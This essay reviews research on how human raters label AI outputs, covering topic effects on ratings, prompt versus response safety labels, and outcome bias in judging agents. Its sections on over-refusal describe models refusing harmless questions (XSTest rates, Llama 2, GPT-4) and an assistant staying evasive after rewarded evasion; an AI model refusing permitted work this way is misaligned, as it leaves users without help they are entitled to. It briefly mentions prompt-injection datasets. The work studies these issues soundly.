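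Prolific also found that a single factor explained 65% of the variance in the five answers people gave about each pair. Most participants apparently formed one overall impression of which model they preferred, and it carried over to their marks for style, trust and the other qualities. The 65% is a share of variance among ratings, while the 66% accuracy is a rate of correct guesses, so Prolific's view that their similarity is probably no coincidence seems doubtful. The finding is more useful as a warning that the answers on a form with many questions may contain little more information than a single answer. If people rated one response at a time, their overall impression could include how they felt about the subject, but HUMAINE's five questions all compare two models on the same subject.

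The project's data contain one hint that the subject and the response interact. People sometimes chose one model as the overall winner but preferred the other on trust, and these cases clustered in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. Such subjects may change how people weigh trust against other qualities. However, participants chose their own subjects, so people who discuss religion with a chatbot may judge differently from those who discuss football. Upsetting subjects were also probably a small part of the data. In the earlier run that Petrova and colleagues describe, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information and 10.5% were about personal advice.

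Prolific's report argues that ordinary people have better taste than the field assumes. That may well be right, but the company analyzed its own data, and because it sells access to research participants, it has a commercial interest in showing that their votes reflect quality. The experiment on motives also recruited its participants through Prolific, as did PRISM, the dataset that comes closest to showing how single ratings vary by subject.

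### Scores by topic in PRISM

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people from 75 countries to hold about six conversations each. Two were about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100, which they couldn't see. Each person therefore rated answers on several subjects, which is needed to detect an effect of topic on ratings of individual answers.

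Comparing average scores by topic would not be enough to show whether raters are judging the subject or the response, because models often avoid controversial questions and their answers to those questions may deserve lower scores. For example, one participant asked whether any religion accepts killing in some circumstances, and two models answered with only a question mark. Both answers scored 1, about as low as scores go, but the grim subject was clearly not the reason.

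*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large the topic effect could be. It adjusts PRISM's scores for differences in how well the models do overall, then compares the scores that one person gave to two unrelated models' answers to the same message. If the subject raised or lowered both scores, they would be correlated. The correlation was 0.14, so only about 14% of the remaining variance was shared by the two scores.

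Even that 14% isn't all due to the topic. Some people score everything generously, and different people scored identical exchanges very differently, so much of it could come from differences between raters. But PRISM's format may also hide part of the topic effect. Participants saw the answers together and spread their scores widely, with a typical gap of 52 points between the best and the worst. If someone uses most of the slider for every prompt, the topic has little room to shift all the scores at once. The topic effect might be larger if people saw one answer at a time.

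Kirk and colleagues found more direct evidence for interactions in PRISM, where the ranking of models depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr, an open model, did very well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. People may want different things from a conversation about abortion than from one about recipes. Or Claude 2 may have handled controversy worse, in which case raters may have applied the same standard throughout.

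Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied the raters more directly by looking at features of the answers. They compared each of 29,347 answers only with other answers to the same message from the same person, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. This removes the topic effect and the rater's general generosity, so any remaining effect is a response effect or an interaction.

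Length had the largest effect of any response feature. An answer one standard deviation longer than usual scored 5.6 points higher. HUMAINE's voters didn't favor longer answers, and the difference may be because PRISM's models were told to stay under 50 words. A little more detail is often welcome in answers that short. Refusals and disclaimers, such as a reminder that the model is an AI, lowered scores by 2.1 points per standard deviation.

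Three features of the response interacted with the subject of the conversation. When the topic was controversial, the reward for length was 1.7 points larger and the penalty for refusal language was 1.2 points smaller. Staying close to the wording and subject of the message also had a smaller effect on ratings.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found less sign that the models' relative standing depends on the subject. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned and all talked to the same four models about four assigned kinds of subject, including their emotional wellbeing. The models' relative standing didn't change significantly between subjects, whether participants chose, ranked or rated them. This is a better test in some ways, because every participant covered every kind of subject with every model. But all four models were versions of Llama, Meta's open model,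 so their order was less likely to change than that of the 21 more varied models in PRISM.

Refusals show the most consistent interaction across these studies. Their ratings fell less when the user had a malicious motive, and refusal language lowered ratings less when the subject was controversial. Raters like Ruth would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the refusals were better in those cases. In the experiment on motives, the refusals were identical, so only the motive or the group could have changed their scores. PRISM has no such control. Chen and colleagues counted phrases, and the same phrase can appear in better or worse responses. A sentence in which the model declines to take sides may introduce a fair summary of the abortion debate, but in reply to a request for a recipe it is just a failure to answer.

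## Do safety labels mark a dangerous request or a dangerous response?

Some safety labels describe the request and others describe the response. The two often differ, because models give safe responses to most dangerous requests. People seem able to distinguish a dangerous request from a dangerous response when they are clearly asked about the response. But raters have rewarded models for evading difficult subjects, and a model trained on those labels can learn to refuse harmless questions too.

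A safety label is a judgment of whether a prompt, a response or the pair is harmful. Developers use these labels to train reward models and to train filters that block harmful text.

### One request, seven responses

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared labels for prompts with labels for responses. They took 6,000 prompts, already labeled benign or malicious, from four public datasets and had seven open models respond to each one. An AI judge then classified each response by whether it complied with a malicious intent. In one example, a user asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help in case the user has lost access to their own network, while another starts listing steps, but the prompt's label is the same in both cases.

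The two labels matched for 50.46% of 41,944 prompt-response pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.06.

These figures mostly reflect how rarely the models gave harmful responses. About 53% of the prompts were malicious but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, so the prompt and response labels couldn't have matched more than 51% of the time, even if every harmful response had followed a malicious prompt. The published totals imply that over 95% of the harmful responses did. A benign label therefore predicted a safe response very well, but a malicious label was a poor predictor of a harmful one, since at least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe. Responses also varied by model, with 509 prompts drawing a harmful response from at least one model but only 18 drawing one from all seven.

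Two people labeled 1,050 of the pairs to check the AI judge. They agreed with each other 92.57% of the time, but their labels matched the prompt's label only 61% and 57% of the time. If they had called a response harmful whenever the request was harmful, their labels would have matched the prompt's far more often.

The two people's agreement is weaker than it looks because most responses were safe, so chance alone would have produced 78% agreement. Their kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.66. One of them marked 161 responses harmful and the other marked 103. By my arithmetic, 68 of their 78 disagreements were over responses that only the harsher rater called harmful. That looks like a difference in standards, though a stronger reaction to the subject could produce the same pattern.

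The gap between human raters' judgments and the prompts' labels is also inflated. For 2,658 of the 3,178 malicious prompts, the label came from datasets of prompt injections, which are attempts to make a model ignore its earlier instructions. An injection can ask for something harmless, such as a poem. A rater who reacted only to the subject would have called many of these prompts harmless, so disagreeing with the label doesn't prove that a rater ignored the subject. The other 520 prompts were plainly harmful instructions and would make a fairer test, but the published agreement rates combine the two kinds. The audit is decent evidence that people can separate a request from a response when one model refuses and another complies, but weaker evidence that they can do so in subtler cases.

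### Judging the pair, or each part alone

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had crowdworkers judge each question and answer together. The instructions explained that an appropriate answer to an unsafe question can remove the risk and make the pair safe. Workers checked each pair against 14 categories of harm, such as self-harm and financial crime, and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them.

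Judging the prompt and response as a pair catches responses that are harmful only in context. In one example from the instructions, a user makes an antisemitic claim about who controls the world's finances, and the model answers "I agree!" The answer is harmless by itself, but the pair is unsafe because nothing in it opposes the claim.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead asked raters separately whether the request was harmful, whether the response was a refusal, and whether the response was harmful. Raters were told to judge harm in the request without considering the response, and harm in the response without considering the request. Three people labeled each of 1,725 request-response pairs. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.55 on harm in the request, 0.72 on refusal and 0.50 on harm in the response. The instruction to ignore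 the request may have made harm in the response harder to judge, because a rater who followed it couldn't know what a response such as "I agree!" was agreeing with.

The question about refusal provides information that harm labels don't. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A correct answer and a refusal to assist with violence are both harmless, so harm labels alone wouldn't show that the refusal was absurd.

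*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety benchmark from a consortium of companies and academics. Raters had to judge the response given the prompt, and could not mark a response unsafe just because it wasn't clearly safe. The second rule is a sensible guard against a topic effect, since unease about the subject isn't enough to justify the label. Three experienced raters agreed unanimously on 85.4% of 1,320 responses, with an average kappa of 0.79. Rao and colleagues' raters agreed much less, but many of their prompts disguised a harmful request, while the benchmark's prompts were deliberately clear-cut, so the better agreement may have little to do with the instructions.

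### Separate votes for helpfulness and harmlessness

Raters can also be torn between a response that helps and one that avoids harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used the same labeling scheme as Ji and colleagues, in which raters first label each response safe or unsafe, then rank the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal for harmlessness. With a form like this, Ruth could rank the careful letter to the driver first for helpfulness and a refusal first for harmlessness, instead of combining both opinions in a single choice.

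When Dai and colleagues asked raters for one overall preference, the raters agreed 61.65% of the time. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Researchers who checked a tenth of the labels approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones.

I wouldn't put much weight on the higher agreement. In Ji and colleagues' larger dataset, agreement on the separate rankings was 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, about the same as for the combined preference. Some agreement was also automatic, because raters saw the safety labels before ranking the responses for harmlessness and had to put every safe response above every unsafe one. When ranking for helpfulness, they had to disregard law and morality. Still, a narrower question is easier to agree on, which is a benefit.

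The project's early difficulties are better evidence that the question matters. For the first two weeks, Ji and colleagues rejected every batch of labels they inspected. They and the crowdworkers disagreed about what counts as a harmless response to a harmful prompt, and about how a model should handle subjects such as gun control. Replacing one broad judgment of harm with the 14 specific ones raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Practice probably helped too, since agreement kept rising over two months.

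### A safety limit can bring the topic effect back

Comparing responses to the same prompt cancels a pure topic effect, but the safe and unsafe labels let it back in. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model, C, on the harmlessness labels. A higher cost means more harm. If raters ranked response y₁ as more harmful than y₂, the cost model's loss for that pair is

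−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(x, y₂))

where s is +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. The first term is the usual comparison, in which a pure topic effect cancels. The other two terms push each cost above or below zero. If raters call every response on some subject harmful, the cost model learns a high cost for all of them.

The language model then learns to earn the highest average reward it can while keeping its average cost below a limit, which is zero in the simplest case. Suppose the only prompt is the request for the letter to the driver, with these rewards and costs:

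| Response | Reward | Cost | Cost if the death upsets raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful letter | 3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |

With the original costs, the careful letter is within the limit, so the model writes it every time. If the death upsets raters enough to add 1.5 to both costs, the gap between the responses stays the same, but the letter now exceeds the limit. The model can keep its average cost at zero only by refusing at least half the time.

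Real training averages the cost over many prompts. Dai and colleagues enforce the limit with a single multiplier, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward and rises when the average cost is too high. Harsh labels on one subject could therefore make the model more cautious about every other subject.

I don't know whether this happened. Grief isn't one of the 14 harm categories, so the letter might have been fairly safe from it, but "controversial topics" is one. The results don't suggest that the model became more likely to refuse requests in general. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the model much more helpful than the starting model.

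### What newer datasets record

More recent projects have largely kept these designs. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on separate preferences clearly beat those trained on a single preference, although the training methods also differed. *SGM* (2025) describes BeaverTails-V, a 2025 dataset that extends the separate helpfulness and safety preferences to questions about images. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also uses separate labels and seeks stronger guarantees that the trained model will stay within the safety limit.

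The definition of a harmful response has changed. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the instructions that researchers give to AI judges. Some judges are told to check only whether the response contains harmful material. Under more recent instructions, they also check whether it addresses the request and gives enough detail to be useful. *HarmMetric Eval* counts a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful, so if a model answers a request for a weapon with "Sure" and adds nothing of substance, the response doesn't count as harmful. AI judges tended to overrate the harm in such responses even when instructed to treat them as harmless. They may have been reacting to the request or to the model's apparent willingness to comply.

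Topic affected the ratings of older automated tools more clearly. Ji and colleagues gave the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter, the text of malicious questions together with GPT-3.5's answers. It flagged text on sexual subjects regardless of how appropriate the answer was, apparently because of keywords. Human raters judged nearly all of GPT-3.5's answers harmless.

Labels made for one purpose can also look wrong when reused for another. *CourtGuard* (2026) rechecked part of the BeaverTails data against written safety policies and reversed some of the labels. Most reversals happened because the original raters had judged the question and answer as a whole, or because BeaverTails' list of harms didn't match the one in the policies. Mishra and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by publishing the prompt's label, the model's name and the response's label together.

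### When raters reward evasion

Even when raters label the response instead of the request, they still have to decide which safe response to prefer. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable message, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs.

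Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, then chose the more harmless of two responses. Raters can find almost nothing to object to in a flat refusal, but they can find more to dislike in a response that engages with the subject and explains why it won't help. Sensitive subjects would also have come up mostly when someone was trying to provoke the model, so the labels probably included few cases in which a person sincerely asked about a difficult subject and raters preferred a full answer.

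This is an interaction, like the milder reaction to refusals in the experiment on users' motives, so comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't remove it.

For the new evaluations, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive response when both were equally harmless. They say this is why two older models, one trained only to be helpful and the other to be both helpful and harmless, didn't differ more in their harmlessness scores. If so, this instruction changed how harmless the same model appeared to be. Ji and colleagues later gave raters a similar rule, which counted a flat refusal as safe but ranked an answer that added advice, facts or moral guidance as safer.

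Anthropic also stopped using human labels for harmlessness in training. An AI model instead compared responses using a short list of written principles, while people continued to label helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant, which explained its objections to harmful requests, over assistants trained on human harmlessness labels. This fits the diagnosis that the old labels were at fault, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the new method also had the model criticize and revise its own responses before the comparisons began.

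### How a model learns to refuse harmless questions

A model can learn to refuse too much even when every label is right. Suppose a reward model estimates how much better a refusal is than an answer with the formula

gap = −3 + w × (alarming words) + v × (harmful purpose)

where each feature is 1 if the prompt has it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that the training data contain only two kinds of prompt. Everyday questions have neither feature, and answering them wins by 3 points. Harmful requests have both, and refusing them wins by 3.

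These labels require w + v to equal 6, but they don't determine either number separately. The question about killing a Python process has an alarming word and no harmful purpose, so its gap is w − 3. If the reward model puts all the weight on harmful purpose, w is 0 and the answer scores 3 higher than the refusal. If it puts all the weight on alarming words, w is 6 and the refusal scores 3 higher. If it splits the weight evenly, w is 3 and the two responses score the same.

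The remedy is to add harmless questions that contain alarming words. If raters prefer answering those questions to refusing them by 3 points, w has to be 0. Rao and colleagues included prompts like this when they trained their safety classifier. But if raters also prefer a refusal when a harmless question is about an upsetting subject, as Ruth does with the letter, adding such questions teaches the model to refuse them.

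*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test for this problem, with 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. One safe question asks where to buy a can of coke. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions. These 2023 rates don't describe current models.

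Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models were too sensitive to particular words. That explains the can of coke example, but it may not explain every refusal. When asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, Llama 2 identified the question as being about a game but still refused to answer. GPT-4 refused 52% of questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number, but very few questions of most other kinds. It seems to have applied a rule about privacy too broadly.

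### How much of this comes from labels?

Changing the system prompt can substantially change how often a model refuses safe questions, without any new labels. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt, full refusals of safe questions fell from 38% to 14%. Adding a cautious system prompt to a model that Mistral had deliberately released without moderation raised them from 0.8% to 9.6%.

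So about 24 of Llama 2's 38 points depended on its system prompt. Preference labels may have contributed to those 24 points too, because a model's training affects how strongly it reacts to a cautious instruction. The other 14 points did not necessarily come from preference labels, since Llama 2 could also have learned to refuse by imitating example responses.

Filters outside the model can add refusals. In a test by Rao and colleagues, a version of Llama 3 refused 7.6% of benign prompts. The rate rose to 20.8% with the stricter version of a filter called Aegis-Guard, and to 8.0% with Rao and colleagues' own filter. Developers train such filters on safety labels, so labels may still contribute to these refusals, but those labels aren't the preferences that shaped the model's responses.

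In a 2026 study, Mishra and colleagues gave the filter Llama Guard only the prompts, and about 95% of the prompt-response pairs it flagged had safe responses. After they retrained it on their own labels and let it read the responses too, the figure was 25%. These figures don't measure over-refusal, because many of the safe responses were probably refusals already, and blocking a refusal takes little away from the user.

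Mishra and colleagues also cite newer work on models that refuse too much. OR-Bench (2025), like XSTest, tests models on safe prompts that look unsafe. A 2026 study traced over-refusal to a small set of attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier words influence the next one, and reduced it by suppressing them. This helps locate over-refusal inside the model, but it doesn't show whether preference labels or some other part of training caused it.

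One experiment suggests that preference labels don't generally teach models to refuse. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on a single overall preference, it became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Many of the prompts were harmful, yet raters giving a single preference seem to have mostly chosen helpful responses. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who rewarded evasion, were choosing the more harmless response. The difference may come more from what each group had to choose than from how they felt about the subjects of the prompts.

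## Do judgments of an agent's actions follow its decisions or its results?

Judgments of an agent's actions depend partly on its decisions and partly on its results. People who watch an agent play a simple game consider the position it has reached, not just the points it has collected. When luck determines the outcome, people also tend to rate the same decision higher if the outcome is good. Changing the question people are asked can shift what they judge, but the shifts were small in the experiments that changed only the question.

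An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as a program that drives a van around a small map. Nobody can calculate how good the careful letter to the driver is, but in a small game the experimenter sets the rewards and can calculate both how well the agent chose and how much reward it collected. When the agent chose better in one stretch of play but collected more in another, a person's preference between the two is evidence of whether that person was judging decisions or results.

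### Three ways to score the same moves

Suppose a van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin it picks up and 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the game. The van starts five moves from the destination, and a rater compares two clips of three moves each. On path A, the van drives away from the destination, picks up two coins and ends eight moves away. On path B, it drives toward the destination, picks up no coins and ends two moves away.

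*Partial return* is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Path A earns −3 + 2 = −1 and path B earns −3, so A looks better.

*Regret* measures how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones. Let V\*(s) be the most reward an agent can expect from situation s onward if it always chooses well. Let Q\*(s, a) be what it can expect if it takes action a first and chooses well after that. (Here a is an action, not the topic effect.) Then

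regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

summed over the moves in the clip. The best available move has a Q\* equal to V\*, so it adds nothing. In this game, a van that is d moves away can expect 50 − d points. Each move in the wrong direction wastes 2 points, one for the move and one for the extra move back, and each coin recovers 1. Path A therefore has a regret of 6 − 2 = 4, and path B has a regret of 0.

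*Change in expected return* compares the agent's prospects before and after the clip:

change = (rewards in the clip + V\* at the end) − V\* at the start

For path A this is −1 + 42 − 45 = −4, and for path B it is −3 + 48 − 45 = 0. These are the regrets with the sign reversed, as they always are when nothing in the game is random.

If people choose by one of these scores with some noise, the same σ function as in the Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between the paths into a probability:

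| Score | Path A | Path B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 | 0.88 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 4 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Change in expected return | −4 | 0 | 0.02 |

Regret and change in expected return differ only when chance is involved. Suppose the van could instead enter a one-way tunnel from its starting point. The move subtracts 1 point, and the van comes out either one move from the destination or 21 moves away, with equal probability. The expected return from the two exits averages 39 points, so Q\* is 38 and the regret is 45 − 38 = 7, wherever the van comes out. The change in expected return is +3 if it comes out at the near exit and −17 if it comes out at the far one.

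An ordinary step toward the destination has a regret of 0 and a change in expected return of 0. A rater comparing it with the lucky trip through the tunnel will almost always choose the ordinary step if they go by regret, because regret is the only one of the three scores that ignores luck and measures the decision itself. A rater who goes by change in expected return will choose the tunnel 95% of the time, and one who goes by partial return will have no preference, because both clips earned −1.

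### What people's choices fit best

Researchers studying learning from preferences had mostly assumed that people compare partial returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead, and tested both ideas. They taught online workers the rules of a van game much like the one above, in which hitting a sheep also took away 50 points and ended the game. The workers drove the van themselves, then chose between the two clips in each of 40 to 50 pairs. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

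The loss used to measure each model's fit is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to giving people's choices probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57%, so regret fits better than partial return, but neither model predicts individual choices very well. In pairs with the same gap in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's position.

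This shows that people look ahead, but not that they judge decisions instead of results. Nothing in the game was random, so regret and change in expected return gave identical predictions. One of the paper's illustrations has the same ambiguity. One car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. Partial return is higher for the first car because it hasn't lost anything yet. Most people would presumably choose the second, but that could be because its driver acted well or because it is now safe. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the labeling form can influence which they do.

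Whether raters judge decisions or results matters for training because results alone may not show whether a risk was worth taking. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. A rater who always picks the better result will rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last. The ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then lose points on average. The agent therefore can't learn from such labels whether to gamble, however many it gets. It can learn this from labels based on regret, because a rater who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even if it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9. Noise in result-based labels helps somewhat, since raters who pick the better result less reliably when the gap is small give some information about the size of the gap.

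With real labels, the practical difference was modest. When Knox and colleagues trained on about 18 to 90 choices at a time, the method that assumed regret learned to play nearly perfectly more often than the one that assumed partial return. With about 180 or more, both methods always did. The researchers had collected a second set of choices purely to help the partial return method. Without them, it learned to play worse than a van moving at random.

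*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) helps explain why algorithms that assume people judge by partial return often work even if people judge by regret. In that case, the algorithm learns Q\* − V\*, the amount by which each action falls short of the best one, and treats it as the reward. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q\* − V\* will still choose well.

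### Changing the form to change the judgment

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to judge by a particular score. They ran five experiments, each with randomly assigned groups and an unaltered form for comparison.

In the first experiment, the researchers showed people each clip's partial return or its regret but didn't tell them to use it. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the scores, had them practice with feedback, and then asked which path scored highest. The third used the same training but then switched to a new game about a spaceship. The last two changed only the question, though the final one also added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the score the researchers wanted people to use.

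| What changed | People per group | Target score | Unaltered form | Altered form | Significant shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | 39 to 43 | Partial return | 48.6 | 75.3 | Yes |
| | | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 53.7 | 75.5 | Yes |
| | | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0 | 86.3 | Yes |
| | | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 | No |
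| Question only | 9 | Partial return | 54.8 | 65.2 | Yes |
| | | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 | No |
| Question only, with random tunnels | 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8 | 69.4 | No |
| | | Regret | 65.9 | 61.2 | No |

Displaying a score or teaching people to use it clearly worked, at least within the same game. These groups had either the answer on the screen or explicit instructions, so the result mostly shows that people can apply a rule. People trained on regret agreed with their rule more than people trained on partial return did, with average ratings of 6.3 and 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The groups with unaltered forms also matched regret more often than partial return, which left less room to push people toward regret.

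Training people to use regret had no effect on their labels in the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning two games and a difficult calculation tired people. People trained on regret reported more trouble focusing than those trained on partial return (2.4 versus 1.2 on a 7-point scale) and less confidence in their calculations.

### One question, three wordings

The fourth experiment is a split ballot much like Rugg's. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people, and each person judged about 50 pairs of clips.

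Asking about immediate outcomes moved people toward partial return by a statistically significant ten percentage points or so. Asking about decision-making made no significant difference. The simplest explanation is that people who are just asked for a preference already consider where the van is heading. Asking them about good decisions would then change little, while asking about immediate outcomes would give them a reason to stop considering the van's direction.

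This is weak evidence, though. The statistical test treated each pair of clips as a separate observation, but each person supplied a ninth of their group's labels, so one person's unusual reading of "outcomes" could explain much of the shift. After the labeling, the researchers also removed 33 of the 60 participants, mostly for failing to show that they understood the game. They removed 9 of the 18 people asked about outcomes and 13 of the 22 asked about decision-making, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

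Only the fifth experiment could separate good decisions from good luck. Its three groups answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers intended the last question to make people consider where the van ended up, which change in expected return also takes into account. Neither new question moved people significantly toward its target, but the last one unintentionally shifted them significantly toward *regret*, as measured by loss.

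Even the answers to the unaltered question don't settle whether people were judging the decisions, the van's luck or some mixture. Change in expected return matched 67.8% of that group's choices, and regret matched 65.9%. The two scores differ only when a clip includes a tunnel, so many pairs can't be used to tell them apart. The result is mainly a warning for people writing labeling forms, because a question that seems to ask for one kind of judgment can produce another.

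The researchers also trained agents on the labels. In the fourth experiment, both new questions led to near-perfect play more often than the ordinary question when the algorithm assumed the matching score. This included the decision-making question, which had barely changed the labels. The researchers compared the learning curves by eye, without a statistical test, so that improvement may be noise. In the game with tunnels, the question about which path to start with led to better play when the algorithm assumed change in expected return. The decision-making question helped with larger sets of labels, but with smaller ones it made no difference or made play worse.

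In the other experiments, labels closer to the target score usually led to better play. The exception was the group trained on partial return in the original van game. Their labels fit the algorithm's assumption much better than the unaltered group's did, but agents learned less from them. Under this assumption, the algorithm needs pairs in which one path ends early to learn the overall level of reward, and the clips included too few of them. Adding 50 simulated labels for such pairs improved the results. Getting people to judge the right thing therefore isn't enough if the examples leave out information the algorithm needs.

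### Good decisions that turn out badly

Psychologists call it *outcome bias* when people rate a decision by how it turned out, even though they know everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this in five experiments with 20 to 111 people each.

In the first study, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was good.

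People reading medical cases might wonder whether the physician knew something more, so another experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the choice to take the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

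The bias also affected whom people trusted to choose for them. In the last experiment, 111 students imagined another student choosing between an ordinary deck of cards and one with an unknown mix of red and black. A red card won money for both students. In one version, the other student tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. A loss suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, so switching makes sense after a loss but not after a win. Yet after two losses, 12 people became less willing to let the student choose for them and 3 became more willing. After two wins, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

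Baron and Hershey also asked eight students in the first experiment whether results should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. A rater can therefore intend to judge only an agent's decisions and still rate the same decision higher when it turns out well.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was larger when a physician made the decision (1.10 standard deviations) than when the patient did (0.77). Among the 44 people who said the result shouldn't count, the gap was still 0.75 points. Most people in this sample thought the result *should* count, however, rating its importance above 4 out of 5 on average. They may have been applying a different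 standard from the students in 1988, rather than failing to follow their own.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, has a similar result. The same decision scored 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a failure. In a later wave, the scores were 1.64 and 1.04. The wording of the question suggests that the people who read about a failure also saw a lower risk of death, 2% instead of 8%. If so, the failed decision scored lower even though it had better odds.

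The bias may not extend to every kind of judgment. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tested whether chance results affect how *ethical* people think a decision was, and did not find the original effect in its main planned analysis. The evidence for the well-replicated finding also comes largely from a single story about a heart patient. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that rated the decision without learning the result, so their experiment can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

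### From a van to a language model's long task

When a rater compares two drafts of a letter, each draft is a single action with no later steps, so partial return and regret imply the same preferences. The distinction matters when a language model works as an agent, taking many steps whose effects depend partly on luck.

Suppose the woman has finished her letter and asks an agent to get it to the driver. In one run, the agent asks the court's victim liaison office to pass it on, and the office doesn't reply before the run ends. In another, the agent finds a likely address online and mails the letter there, and the address is right. A rater who judges by results will prefer the second run, although a wrong guess would have sent a stranger an account of her brother's death.

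A rater's reaction to the subject can cancel when they compare two runs about the same death, but luck affects each run separately and doesn't cancel. Luck can average out over many runs, but comparisons record only which run was better, not by how much. Suppose guessing the address works 90% of the time. A correct guess is worth 1 point more than using the liaison office, and a wrong one, which sends the letter to a stranger, is worth 20 points less. Guessing loses 1.1 points on average, but raters who always choose the better result will favor it in 90% of comparisons. A reward model given only the agent's actions will then score guessing 2.2 points higher. A model that is also given the results can learn to score the bad ones low, but it may still underestimate how bad they are.

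*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, makes the same objection to scoring decisions by their results. One alternative is to score each choice against a list of correct ones, but the researchers found they couldn't produce a credible list under realistic conditions. Human raters of long tasks have the same difficulty. The van game's players knew every reward and could see the whole map, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work on a large program may not know what the best next step was. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that regret assumes people can recognize good choices, which is less true when they lack expertise.

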